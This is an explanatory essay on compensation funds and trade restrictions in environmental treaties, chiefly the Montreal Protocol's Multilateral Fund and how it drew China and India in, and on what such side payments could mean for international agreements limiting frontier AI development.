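# Compensation funds and side payments in environmental treaties as models for AI

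## How side payments work and the treaty funds that make them

Several environmental treaties have funds that pay developing countries to join and comply. The best known is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which states agreed to give up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that thin the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that screens out most ultraviolet light. Since 1991, a fund under that treaty has paid poorer countries' costs of switching to other substances. Two larger funds, the Global Environment Facility and the Green Climate Fund, finance work under treaties on issues such as climate change, biodiversity and mercury. Economists call these transfers side payments, meaning money or other benefits that a state receives so that it joins or keeps an agreement it would otherwise refuse. Some researchers who study possible treaties on artificial intelligence (AI) propose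 offering states AI technology and resources in exchange for signing.

### Why states hold back

The ozone layer protects everyone, including the citizens of states that did nothing to preserve it. A government can therefore benefit while leaving the expense to others, which economists call free riding. Suppose, for illustration, that ten countries use an ozone-destroying chemical. Giving it up costs a country $3 billion and spares each of the ten, itself included, $1 billion in skin cancers and lost crops. If all ten give it up, each spends $3 billion and gains $10 billion, a net gain of $7 billion. But a country that keeps the chemical while the other nine give it up gains $9 billion and spends nothing. Whatever the others do, a country is $2 billion worse off if it gives up the chemical, because it spends $3 billion and gets back only $1 billion from its own action. If all ten governments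 reason this way, none gives up the chemical and the ozone layer goes unprotected.

Game theorists call this structure the prisoners' dilemma. Within a country, people can escape it by making an agreement that courts will enforce. As the economist Scott Barrett points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), no third party can do this between countries. A state can refuse to sign a treaty, and if it signs, no police force can make it comply. It can also give notice and leave, as Canada did with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. A treaty therefore has to be "self-enforcing", meaning that its members comply because they prefer to.

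Formal models predict that few states will do that without some added incentive. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews about three decades of these models. They usually assume that a country benefits from the production that causes its own emissions and is harmed by everyone's total emissions. An agreement is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. Typically only two or three countries join, and with the quadratic benefit and cost functions that many modellers choose, never more than four do, however many countries there are. The ten-country example shows why. Three countries that act together break even. A fourth member makes each of them $1 billion better off, but any one of the four could instead get $3 billion by leaving while the other three carry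 on. To get larger agreements, modellers have added transfers, punishments and links to other issues, and Grabisch and colleagues find that a cost of leaving can have the same effect.

Ozone was an easier case for the rich countries. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States stood to lose so much from ozone depletion that it would have gained by meeting the Montreal Protocol's requirements even if no other country did. On this account, the key states did not face a prisoners' dilemma. Barrett, however, classes ozone among the problems that resemble one, though only crudely.

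Poorer governments had more reason than Washington to refuse to join the Montreal Protocol. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, a study of around 30 countries over 13 years, found that CFC production rises with income up to about $16,000 (in 1986 dollars) and then falls. Most developing countries were far below that level, and their demand for refrigerators and aerosols had yet to grow, so the study infers that they bear the greatest costs of the treaty. Their refusal would have mattered to other countries too. The study projects that without the Protocol, world CFC production would have tripled over fifty years.

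### The participation condition

A state that looks only to its own interest will join a treaty if

B + P ≥ C + V

where B is what it gains from the treaty as a member, P is the side payment, C is the cost of complying, and V is the value of staying out, including whatever it would enjoy free of charge from the efforts of others. Grabisch and colleagues build a similar requirement into their model under the name of individual rationality: a country must get at least what it could get by acting alone. Sunstein suggests that something like it constrains real governments, though interest groups and moral commitments can sometimes override it.

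The smallest payment that satisfies the condition, C + V − B, is the state's reservation price. In the earlier example, with nine countries already in, B is $10 billion for the tenth, C is $3 billion and V is $9 billion, so its reservation price is $2 billion. Its entry is worth $1 billion to each of the other nine, so any payment between $2 billion and $9 billion leaves all ten better off. If the tenth is a poor country that values the ozone layer a fifth as much as the others do, B falls to $2 billion and V to $1.8 billion. Its reservation price then rises to $2.8 billion, which the nine should still be glad to pay. Trade restrictions against outsiders also help satisfy the condition, by lowering V.

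Real negotiators do not have these numbers. *Adverse Selection and Participation in International Environmental Agreements* treats a treaty as a contract in which developed countries pay less developed ones to help produce a public good, and the costs or benefits of protection are private information. A government that expects compensation has an incentive to overstate C. Donors who cannot verify C may overpay, or offer too little and lose the member.

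Side payments also create another free-rider problem, because each of the nine payers would like the other eight to cover the $2 billion. Barrett accepts that side payments can divide the gains from a treaty so that every country does better than it would with no cooperation. But he argues that by themselves they add almost nothing to the cooperation that states can enforce, and that in the ozone treaty they mainly shifted the problem from cutting rich countries' emissions to getting rich countries to pay for cuts elsewhere.

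Fairness, as well as bargaining, can justify side payments. Wealthy countries did most to cause ozone depletion and climate change, and Sunstein notes that corrective justice may require them to compensate poor countries that accept limits. A treaty can also exempt poor countries from its limits, as Kyoto did with China. *Side Payments or Exemptions* argues that payment could be the more efficient and direct way to be fair, provided that the countries that need to be paid are the developing ones.

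### The funds

The Multilateral Fund opened in 1991 under a deal that the parties to the Montreal Protocol made in London the year before. Industrialised countries pay into it in shares based on the United Nations scale of assessments, the formula used to divide the UN's own budget among its members. The money goes to developing countries that qualify for later deadlines and funding under Article 5 of the Protocol, known as Article 5 countries. Under Article 10, in the Ozone Secretariat's text, it must meet "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance, which are the costs the fund accepts as additional to what the country would have spent anyway. The fund now also pays for cutting hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes for CFCs that don't harm the ozone layer but do warm the climate. By June 2026 the fund had allocated about $4.5 billion, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*.

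The Global Environment Facility (GEF), also founded in 1991, serves six conventions, including those on climate change, biodiversity, desertification and mercury. Its donors are mostly rich countries, but Brazil, China, India and several other recipients also contribute. Developing countries apply through agencies such as the development banks. According to Climate Funds Update's *Global Environment Facility (GEF)*, they may request only the agreed incremental costs of measures that benefit the global environment. The GEF therefore pays for a project's benefits to the rest of the world, while the country covers the benefits to its own citizens. The Global Environment Facility's *The GEF at a Glance* (2026) puts the fund's financing to date at more than $27 billion.

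Other funds deal specifically with climate change. The GEF manages two small ones that help countries adapt to a changed climate. The largest is the Green Climate Fund, which became fully operational in 2015 and supports adaptation and emission cuts in developing countries. Its money comes from voluntary pledges, mostly by developed countries. Developed and developing countries hold equal numbers of seats on its board. Its 2026 report to the climate convention lists $20.4 billion in approved funding.

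All of these funds depend on replenishment, the periodic round in which donors set the budget for the next three or four years. The Multilateral Fund works in three-year periods. An expert panel estimates what developing countries will need to comply, and the parties use this non-binding estimate as the starting point for negotiations. For 2027–2029, the panel estimated $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, as allAfrica reported in *Rwanda* (2026). The parties settled on $695 million at their meeting in Kigali in November 2026. The Ozone Secretariat lists only $360 million of that as new contributions, with the rest carried over from earlier years.

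Recipients have a say in that decision. If consensus fails, Article 10 requires a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both the Article 5 countries and the others. Donors have much more control over the GEF's four-year funding rounds. For the 2026–2030 round, the Global Environment Facility's *GEF-9 Replenishment* lists five seats for recipient countries that do not contribute, all as observers. Pledges to that round had passed $4.5 billion by the November 2026 climate conference, according to the Global Environment Facility's *Governments announce additional $200 million to GEF family of funds at COP31*. Donors do not always pay what they pledge. Climate Funds Update (2026) records that the United States cancelled $3 billion it had promised the Green Climate Fund for 2024–2027, along with $1 billion outstanding from the fund's first round.

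The headline totals also combine different kinds of funding. A recipient keeps a grant but must repay a concessional loan, though on easier terms than a commercial lender would offer. Only the value of those easier terms counts towards P in the participation condition, so a $100 million loan is a much smaller side payment than a $100 million grant. The Multilateral Fund and the GEF work mainly through grants. At the Green Climate Fund, about 44% of approved funding is grants and about a third is senior loans, which borrowers must repay before other debts. By July 2026, the fund had paid out only $6.89 billion of the $20.4 billion approved.

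### What an AI agreement would require

Most proposals for an AI agreement concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but their demands vary greatly. Under the least demanding, a government would license developers on its territory and hold them to common standards. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, describes a plan for an international organisation to certify states. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Monitoring is more intrusive, since states would have to let others see where their chips are and perhaps what runs on them. Stricter agreements would cap training, the stage at which developers build a model by running data through very large numbers of chips, or ban frontier development altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial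 Superintelligence* (2025) would restrict even research that contributes to frontier AI, and would use export controls to keep AI chips and chipmaking equipment from states outside the agreement. It would be phased in, starting with transparency measures. Nearly all such plans rely on controlling compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, because inspectors can count chips, while code and ideas cross borders unseen. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that tracking the location of every AI chip could make a secret data centre much less likely. Most governments also want more compute, so an agreement could offer it as a side payment as well as control it.

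### Three kinds of loss

A state that joins a treaty may give up equipment, income or power, and what a fund would have to pay for depends on which.

The cost of changing equipment is the simplest kind. A refrigerator factory that stops using CFCs needs new machinery and some retraining. It pays for most of this once, and suppliers' invoices show roughly how much it spent. The rule of agreed incremental cost suits such spending well. In an AI agreement, the nearest equivalents would be a licensing office, inspectors, and hardware for monitoring chips.

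Income given up is what a country would have earned from an activity that it stops or never starts. A state that leaves its oil in the ground loses such income every year, but the amount can only be estimated because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. For frontier AI, the estimate could be enormous. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that the signatories would expect unrestricted development to bring a substantial and lasting rise in economic growth, and would give up that rise by signing.

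A state that gives up power loses military, technological or diplomatic position relative to other states. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a race between two states or blocs that, without an agreement, eventually leaves one side securely dominant. What a state loses by stopping then depends on its rival. Neither falls behind if both stop and do not resume, but if the rival continues in secret, the state that stopped may lose its security, and the payment it received will not buy that back. The leader also has more to give up than the runner-up, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that the incentive to sign may depend sensitively on the gap between them.

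The same treaty can impose quite different losses on its members. A country with no frontier developers would mostly need staff and equipment to carry out licensing and chip reporting. The United States and China could also lose income and power, and Article 10 of the Montreal Protocol has no procedure for assigning a monetary value to lost power.

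## The case that compensation brought developing countries into the ozone treaty

The strongest evidence that side payments can bring reluctant states into a treaty comes from the Montreal Protocol's first five years. The 1987 text gave developing countries extra time and a general promise of help, and the two largest, China and India, stayed out. In June 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Several scholars conclude that the two countries joined because of the money.

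### What the 1987 Protocol offered

Under the original Article 5, a developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year could delay compliance for ten years and raise its consumption in the meantime, as long as it stayed below that level. Gallagher, a legal scholar writing soon after the treaty's 1990 revision, notes that the richer parties also promised access to safer substitutes and pledged to "facilitate" subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance to pay for them. They named no sum and set up no body to pay it. Talbot, in *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol* (1992), mistakenly wrote that the treaty did not mention financial assistance, but many poorer governments did see little more than a promise in the text, according to Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental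 Agreements*.

The delay only postponed the cost of giving up CFCs. By 1989 China had twelve factories making CFCs and India had four, and both countries were counting on cheap refrigeration. The substitutes cost more. Talbot gives a 1987 price of $0.50 a pound for CFC-11, a common refrigerant, and a projected 1994 price of $3 a pound for HFC-134a, one of the proposed replacements. Users would also need new equipment.

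Chinese ministries disagreed about whether to join the treaty, as Zhao and Ortolano describe in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2003). The Ministry of Chemical Industry feared that imported substitutes would close newly opened factories. The State Planning Commission thought that China lacked the money and skills to switch to substitutes and that the treaty would slow its growth. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised refrigerator makers, wanted China to join so that those companies could keep exporting to member countries. In 1987 the government asked its environmental agency to coordinate a study of the costs and benefits, and the ministries eventually agreed that China would not sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical aid to developing countries.

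Indian officials objected to the treaty mainly on grounds of fairness and independence. The industrialised countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but consumed 88% of its CFCs, so India argued that they should pay to repair the damage. India also feared having to buy substitutes from a few foreign companies, which some Indian critics called "green imperialism". And the government did not know how to find all the CFC users, since about two-thirds of them were small or informal businesses scattered across the country.

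The rich countries could not go ahead without India and China. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, cites an estimate from the time that these two countries alone would account for a third of the world's CFC consumption by 2008. But getting them to sign on the treaty's 1987 terms would not have been enough. According to figures that Talbot reports, annual CFC production would more than double if China, India, Brazil and Indonesia joined and then used their full allowance. The donors therefore needed these countries both to sign and to switch away from CFCs sooner than the treaty required.

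### The bargain in London

China proposed an international fund in 1989, at the parties' first meeting, in Helsinki, and lobbied for it together with India. The two governments wanted industrialised countries to cover all the extra costs of switching to substitutes. China also wanted the more expensive substitutes free of charge.

The United States at first opposed any fund. Because the sums for ozone were small, Gallagher attributes this to fear of setting a precedent for larger and more expensive environmental problems. As late as May 1990, American negotiators argued that the money should come from the World Bank's existing resources. Nobody knew how much it would cost to switch away from ozone-depleting chemicals. A consultants' study put India's costs alone at $1 billion for 1990–2010. Another study estimated that a worldwide fund would need $240 million to $300 million for its first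 three years. Mostafa Tolba, head of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), gave a range of $2 billion to $10 billion or more over ten to eighteen years. Donors asked for further studies before committing money, which many developing countries saw as stalling.

In London on 29 June 1990, the parties agreed on an interim fund of $160 million for 1991–1993 (UNEP, *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, 1990). They could add up to $80 million, half as much again, when more countries joined. The terms do not name those countries, but the speeches leave little doubt about which ones mattered most. Tolba told the meeting that two of the states still outside represented over a third of mankind, and that such nations needed incentives to skip the CFC stage of industrial development. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, offered at least $9 million,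 rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

India and China attended as observers. After the parties adopted the amendment by consensus, India's representative said the new text met many of the developing countries' concerns and that she would recommend it to her government. China's representative said he would recommend ratification. China ratified in June 1991, and India joined in 1992.

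Even the full $240 million was modest. It came to $80 million a year for all eligible countries, while the consultants' figure for India alone averages $50 million a year. The interim fund also did not extend beyond 1993, as one government outside the treaty pointed out in London. A government deciding whether to join therefore had to consider what the amended treaty promised for later years.

### What the new text promised

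Article 10, in UNEP's text of *The London Amendment* (1990), sets no limit on the agreed incremental costs that the fund must meet. Contributions must be "additional to other financial transfers", so a donor may not count aid it was already giving. This settled, at least on paper, the point that the American negotiators had resisted in May. The London meeting capped each donor's share at 25% for the first three years, which for the United States meant $13.3 million a year. Article 10A covers technology transfer.

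Developing countries also won an equal say over spending. An Executive Committee decides which projects to fund. It has seven members from Article 5 countries and seven from the other parties, and the two groups take turns chairing it. Under UNEP's *Appendices to Decision II/8*, if the members cannot reach consensus, they vote by the same double majority that the parties use for the budget. With all fourteen present, a decision needs ten votes, including at least four from each group. Any four members of either group can therefore block a proposal.

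*The Multilateral Ozone Fund*, a study of how the institution developed, calls these voting rules "an almost revolutionary precedent in North-South relations". They were a compromise, since several developing countries had wanted the fund under the direct authority of the parties, while one large donor had insisted that the World Bank finance the investments. Under the final terms, the World Bank would administer the investment programme under the Executive Committee's supervision. DeSombre thinks the double majority helped persuade each group that the other could not decide alone. China and India, still outside the treaty, had no seats on the first committee.

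### The contingency clause

A fund that depends on future budgets creates a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep its promise. Donors might lose interest in paying once China and India had joined and closed their CFC factories. The negotiators therefore added a contingency clause, which makes developing countries' compliance depend on the delivery of finance and technology.

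The wording changed during the final weeks. UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990) included a proposal that developing countries' obligation to comply "will be subject to" financial assistance and technology transfer. This would have made the obligation conditional, and a government that received no aid could have argued that it had no duty to comply. In the final Article 5(5), developing countries' capacity to fulfil their obligations, and their implementation of the control measures, "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial cooperation" and of technology transfer. The obligation remains in force, and the parties only acknowledge that developing countries will not be able to meet it without help.

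Article 5(6) lets a country notify the treaty's secretariat in writing that it has taken all practicable steps but still cannot meet its obligations because the finance or technology it received was inadequate. The secretariat must immediately send the notice to the other parties, who decide what to do at their next meeting. Until then, Article 5(7) bars them from starting non-compliance procedures against the country. They can extend this protection only by the same double majority that governs the fund.

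When donors fall short, this gives a developing country temporary protection and puts its complaint on the meeting's agenda, which is much less than a right to stop complying. But donors need the support of a majority of the developing countries for any action the meeting takes, and many of those countries will have the same complaint.

It is unclear whether any country has ever given notice under Article 5(6). Developing countries had little reason to do so in the 1990s, because their first binding limit, a freeze on CFC consumption, began only in July 1999. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) dates the first formal submissions about non-compliance to 1995. They concerned Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine, which were not Article 5 countries and so could not use the clause.

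Governments did make the same argument without filing a notice. In 1996 China said it would meet the treaty's requirements provided it received enough money and the technology it needed. In 1999, as the parties prepared to negotiate the next budget, Malaysia warned that without extra funding it would give up CFCs later than planned. DeSombre worried that such threats would become more effective over time, because growing output would let developing countries demand more money to stop production. Industrialised countries had stopped making most of the chemicals, while producers in the developing world had expanded. By the end of the 1990s China made 90% of the world's halons, the ozone-depleting gases used in many fire extinguishers. Much of this leverage came from the ten-year delay, which allowed production to grow while the fund was available to pay for closing it down.

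### How the idea spread in 1992

The donors tried to keep the fund from becoming a model. Under Article 10(10), the fund is "without prejudice to any future arrangements" on other environmental issues, and one large contributor's representative told the London meeting that it should not count as a precedent. Two years later, governments adopted conventions on climate change and biodiversity that both promised money for developing countries' incremental costs.

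The climate and biodiversity conventions also have almost identical contingency clauses, in Articles 4(7) and 20(4) respectively. Under both, how far developing countries carry out their commitments will depend on whether developed countries effectively carry out theirs on finance and technology. DeSombre describes the biodiversity clause as a step beyond the ozone treaty and a response to that treaty's funding shortfalls, but Article 5(5) of the ozone treaty had already established the same link in 1990.

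The 1992 wording favours developing countries more in some respects. It names developed countries as the parties whose performance counts, whereas Article 5(5) refers only to "financial cooperation". Both 1992 clauses state that economic development and eradicating poverty are developing countries' "first and overriding priorities", so a poor country can defend slow progress even when donors have paid in full.

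The 1992 clauses give a country less recourse. Neither convention has an equivalent of Article 5(6) or 5(7), so a government that receives too little cannot send a formal notice or claim protection. A threat not to comply also carries less weight under the climate convention because its requirements are less specific. The Montreal Protocol sets dates by which developing countries must stop consuming listed chemicals, while the climate convention sets no numerical limit on their emissions.

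The financial promises are also looser. Developed countries promised "new and additional" resources for the "agreed full incremental costs" of measures under the two conventions, but unlike Article 10, neither text assigns each donor a share. Both conventions named the GEF as the interim operator of their financial mechanisms, and it relies on voluntary pledges. When its council cannot reach consensus, a decision needs the support of 60% of participating countries and of donors representing 60% of contributions, so either developing countries or a few large donors can block it. The United States has one vote on the Multilateral Fund's committee, like any other member.

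Under the GEF's founding instrument of 1994, a country must be a party to a convention to receive grants in that convention's field. The terms for ozone projects were stricter. Victor reports that the GEF funded these projects in countries in transition from communism, which the Multilateral Fund did not cover, on condition that they complied with the Montreal Protocol and its London Amendment. The climate and biodiversity conventions place few firm duties on governments that join, and governments that stay out give up their claim to grants. The nearly universal membership of those conventions is therefore little evidence of whether the same money could persuade states to accept strict limits.

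### How good the evidence is

DeSombre's argument that the fund brought developing countries into the treaty rests mainly on the order of events. The treaty first offered these countries a delay in complying, which did not persuade most of them to join. Its ban on trade with non-members gave countries that imported CFCs a reason to join, but China and India could make their own and might have supplied other countries outside the treaty. China and India joined after the parties had specified the fund's terms, and almost all developing countries eventually followed.

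This fits the claim that the money was decisive for those two countries, but the trade restrictions were also coming into force in the early 1990s and may have contributed. The wider claim that the fund brought in developing countries generally is harder to support. DeSombre says that Brazil joined in 1992, after the fund's creation, but UNEP lists Brazil among the parties already present in London. About twenty other developing countries were also present as parties, including Egypt, Kenya, Malaysia and Mexico. Some may have expected a fund, because the parties had agreed in Helsinki to develop funding mechanisms, but they joined before anyone had set its terms. The argument is strongest for large countries with their own CFC industries.

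Zhao and Ortolano (2003) call the fund "a driving force" in China's ratification, and Zhao (2002), in *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol*, calls access to it "a major impetus". The 2003 article draws on documents, earlier scholarship and interviews that Zhao conducted, mostly in 1997, with officials at the environmental agency, the State Planning Commission and industrial ministries. The officials told Zhao that the ministries had decided to hold out for aid.

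These interviews took place about six years after ratification, and some interviewees worked in the office that managed the fund's projects. That office had gained equipment, foreign travel and influence from the money, so its staff had reason to think it important. The public record partly supports them, since China had proposed a fund before it joined. But a government that intended to join anyway would also have asked to be paid, and the donors had no reliable way to tell whether payment was necessary. Zhao and Ortolano also report other motives, including exports, China's international image and pressure from its scientists.

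India is in some ways a better test, because it had fewer of these other motives. Pfluger compares the two countries on seven factors, including the structure of government, the state of the industries that used CFCs, the attitude of the environment ministry and the views of scientists. Most of these made ratification more likely in China and less likely in India, where the environment ministry saw the phase-out as costly and unpopular, scientists preferred to work on local pollution, and small businesses feared bankruptcy. India joined anyway, and Pfluger concludes that the London concessions, together with the threat of trade sanctions, changed the balance of costs and benefits in both countries, and that the payments were the dominant factor.

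Pfluger compares earlier studies and puts no figures on the costs or benefits, so the article cannot show how much of the change came from money and how much from sanctions. Pfluger also writes that both countries signed in June 1990, but their representatives had only promised to recommend the text to their governments. Still, the comparison makes it hard to attribute India's decision to enthusiasm for the treaty or to pressure at home.

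China's later conduct shows a limit to what compensation could do. In 1992 the parties amended the treaty to control methyl bromide, a pesticide. China could not receive further grants for demonstration projects on alternatives until it ratified that amendment, but it still had not done so when Zhao and Ortolano published their article in 2003. The environmental agency wanted to ratify, but the agriculture ministry and the state tobacco monopoly were opposed because they did not know whether the alternatives would work on Chinese farms. The fund had helped to win over the chemical and planning ministries, but it did not persuade these two because it could pay only for substitutes that worked.

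DeSombre credits the fund with making universal participation possible but considers the ozone case unusual. The chemicals were few, mostly man-made and mainly used in industry. The countries that worried most about the ozone layer were the ones that had damaged it, so they were willing to regulate their own companies first. Some of the largest CFC producers were developing the replacements and stood to profit from selling them. Pfluger adds that the economic stakes were low because the switch mostly meant replacing one group of chemicals with another. Refrigerator buyers did not care which coolant was inside, as long as it worked.

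## The case that trade restrictions mattered more than money

The Montreal Protocol also put pressure on countries that stayed out, because Article 4 forbids members to trade in CFCs and other controlled substances with non-members. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, credits several features of the treaty, including its permanent limits and the compensation for developing countries, but calls the trade restriction the main incentive to join and comply. If that is right, governments that copied the Multilateral Fund but not Article 4 would leave out the more important incentive.

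### What Article 4 restricts

The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a study from an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes how the restrictions took effect in stages. From January 1990, members had to stop importing CFCs and halons from non-members. The 1987 text let rich members keep exporting to non-members but gave them a reason to persuade those customers to join. The Protocol limits each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, and from 1993 a member could no longer subtract exports to non-members. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 banned such exports outright. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it kept to the treaty's limits.

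Article 4 also covers products that contain the chemicals. A list that took effect in May 1992 included refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosols, fire extinguishers and insulation boards, and members that had not objected to it had a year to ban imports of these goods from non-members. For goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents, the 1987 text only required members to decide within five years whether a ban was feasible. In 1993 an expert panel advised that detecting traces of CFCs in these goods would cost far more than it was worth to the ozone layer, and members dropped the idea.

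A country without CFC factories would lose its supply if it stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, whereas a developing country that joined had an extra ten years to phase the chemicals out. A country with factories could supply itself but risked losing its export markets. South Korea, which joined in 1992, was in the second position. In 1990 it made 52% of the ozone-depleting substances it used, up from 36% a year earlier, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates of the cost of switching away from these substances were much higher than anything it could expect from the Multilateral Fund. But in 1989 it had produced $13.5 billion worth of electronics for export, and its main markets were the United States and Europe.

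The OECD presents Korea as perhaps the most important case of a country joining because of the trade measures, though it also lists other motives, such as aid and the prospect of falling behind technologically. A year later, the parties gave up on applying the trade ban to electronics, so Korea may have joined partly to avoid a ban that turned out to be unworkable.

### Why the threat was credible

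Trade sanctions usually hurt the countries that impose them, so a government may doubt that others will carry out a threat to use them. Barrett argues that the ozone sanctions were credible because of trade leakage. As members cut their output of CFCs, production and use would tend to move to countries outside the treaty, undoing some of the environmental gain and taking business from members. A ban on trade with outsiders stops this, so members benefit from imposing it.

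The Kyoto Protocol lacked that incentive. Its members could suspend a country that broke the rules from trading emission permits. Suspending a large seller would raise the price for every country that buys permits, and suspending a large buyer would cut the income of every country that sells them. Either suspension would hurt some law-abiding members, and Barrett doubts they would agree to it.

According to Barrett's 1999 article, a treaty that can stop members from leaving can also make them comply, because the worst a member can do is behave like an outsider. When Russia threatened not to comply in the 1990s, for example, the other parties hinted that they would restrict its trade, and Barrett judges that this worked. The OECD reports, however, that Russia missed its targets in 1996 and expected to miss them again in 1997, and that the parties responded partly by recommending it for help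 from the GEF.

Barrett also writes that members never had to impose the restrictions on outsiders. The first import bans had in fact been in force since 1990, but the deadline for banning refrigerators and other listed products was May 1993, after China, India and Korea had joined. By 1997 only 24 countries remained outside the treaty. They had a combined population of about 120 million and no significant production or use of the chemicals.

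Barrett attributes only part of the Protocol's success to the treaty's design. Rich countries needed little persuading, because switching from CFCs cost little compared with the damage it prevented, and because the Protocol created a market for the CFC producers' substitutes as it phased out CFCs.

The low cost of replacing CFCs was not obvious in 1987. American users had more than $128 billion worth of equipment that relied on them, and industries insisted that no affordable alternative existed. Substitutes arrived faster and more cheaply than almost anyone had forecast. Texas Instruments, for example, redesigned its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning, and saved over $300,000 a year. Savings like these help explain why countries complied and why later deadlines could be so strict, but they explain less about why governments joined between 1990 and 1992, when most still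 expected the switch to be expensive.

### When payments enlarge an agreement

Barrett's doubts about side payments come from theory as well as from the history of the ozone treaty. But his *International Cooperation for Sale* (2001) identifies an important exception, in a model where each country either pollutes or cuts its pollution. According to the summary in Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge's *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?* (2008), payments can greatly enlarge an agreement if countries differ so strongly that some will certainly not join unless others pay them.

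An invented example with four rich countries and four poor ones shows why. Cutting pollution costs any country 10, and each country's cut is worth 4 to every rich country and 1 to every poor one.

Without payments, three rich countries cut. Each gains 12 from the three cuts and spends 10, which leaves it 2 ahead. If one of them left, the other two would gain only 8 each for their 10, so they would stop too, and the country that left would end up with nothing. The fourth rich country gains 12 without spending anything. If it joined, it would gain 16 and spend 10, leaving only 6, so it stays out. A poor country will never cut at its own expense, because it would spend 10 and gain just 8 even if all eight countries cut.

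Now suppose the three rich members can pay poor countries to cut. A poor country that cuts spends 10 and gets back 1, so it would accept no less than 9. Each cut is worth 12 to the three members together. They pay 36 in total, or 12 per member, for cuts by all four poor countries, and seven of the eight countries now cut.

| | Without payments | With payments |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that cut | 3 | 7 |
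| Net gain of each rich member | 2 | 6 |
| Net gain of the fourth rich country | 12 | 28 |
| Net gain of each poor country | 3 | 6 |

No rich member wants to leave. If one did, each cut would be worth only 8 to the remaining two, less than the 9 they would pay a poor country for a cut or the 10 they would spend making one themselves. They would stop buying and making cuts, and the country that left would get nothing instead of 6. A poor country gets 6 whether it sells its cut for 9 or refuses, so it will sell at any price slightly above 9.

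The fourth rich country still prefers to stay out, where it gets 28. As a member it would get 32 from eight cuts, spend 10 on its own and pay 9 towards the others, which leaves 13. The three members might consider paying it to join too, since its cut would cost them 6 and be worth 12 to them. But that would tempt each of them to leave, because the other three rich countries would be enough to keep the agreement worthwhile. Paying poor countries to join doesn't create this problem, because they could never take over as payers.

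This is why payments between similar countries achieve so little. Michael Hoel and Kerstin Schneider, whose work Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge discuss, even found that the prospect of payment can reduce the number of countries in an agreement, because countries wait to be paid before joining.

The example depends on how the remaining countries react when a payer leaves. It assumes that the two remaining rich countries consider only their own gains. If they and the four poor countries decided as a single bloc, each cut would be worth 12 to the bloc, so the six would keep cutting and the country that left would be better off.

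Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge do treat the recipients as full members, and they let countries choose how much to emit. When countries differ only in the cost of cutting emissions, payments buy little cooperation. As the group grows, the countries with cheap cuts have more to gain by leaving, and the money available to keep them doesn't grow as fast. When countries differ in how much pollution harms them, payments can buy more cooperation as the difference grows, but only one or two of the badly harmed countries pay.

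The ozone treaty resembles this second case, since rich governments worried much more about the ozone layer than poor ones did. Barrett's own theory therefore implies that the Multilateral Fund was important in bringing developing countries into the treaty. It also implies that such a fund cannot stop a rich country from leaving others to pay.

### Why sanctions may have needed the money

The fourth rich country would join if exclusion from trade cost it more than 15, the difference between 28 and 13. A trade penalty above 9 would also bring in the poor countries without any payment. But each poor country would then spend 10 to gain 8, leaving it worse off than with no treaty.

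Barrett himself raises the main objection to relying on sanctions alone, which is that they can be unfair. His 1999 article argues that members may fairly punish a free rider, but not a country that has little interest in the benefit. In the Montreal Protocol, compensation "help[s] to make the threat to impose sanctions" fair. The 2008 article adds that countries that see an agreement as unjust may retaliate, which could start a trade war.

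Compensation may also have discouraged legal challenges to the sanctions. Barrett thinks Article 4 fairly obviously conflicts with the world trade rule against discriminating between trading partners, but no government had brought a complaint by 1997, when the OECD reviewed the question. A country that had joined and was receiving grants had little reason to bring one.

Payments can make a trade threat more believable as well as fairer. Eichner and Pethig (2015) simulated a climate agreement whose members threaten to stop trading with countries that stay out. Depending on how much the countries differed, the embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive. In some cases the threat would have held a global agreement together if it had been believable, but members would have been better off not carrying it out. Payments between members made the threat believable in some of those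 cases.

Grabisch and colleagues combine a penalty for leaving an agreement with a sharing of gains. In their example, three of four countries suffer from pollution. Without the penalty, the only stable agreements are between two of those three. The unaffected country would gain 1.42, in the model's units, by leaving an agreement of all four, so a penalty of at least that much makes the full agreement stable. The members then divide their joint payoff so that the unaffected country receives 4.5, the same as it would have had alone, instead of 3.08.

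The penalty for leaving, which Grabisch and colleagues interpret as damage to a country's reputation, keeps members in but does not attract outsiders. On the model's probabilities, about four-fifths of the possible sequences still end with two members. Article 4 is stronger because it also penalises countries that never joined.

A trade ban is also weaker when few countries have joined, because outsiders can still trade with one another. Each new member shrinks that outside market and makes joining more attractive to the rest. China and India were large enough for their membership to make a difference. The OECD concludes that the Multilateral Fund was critical in bringing them in, and that the trade restrictions then made it worthwhile for practically every other country to follow.

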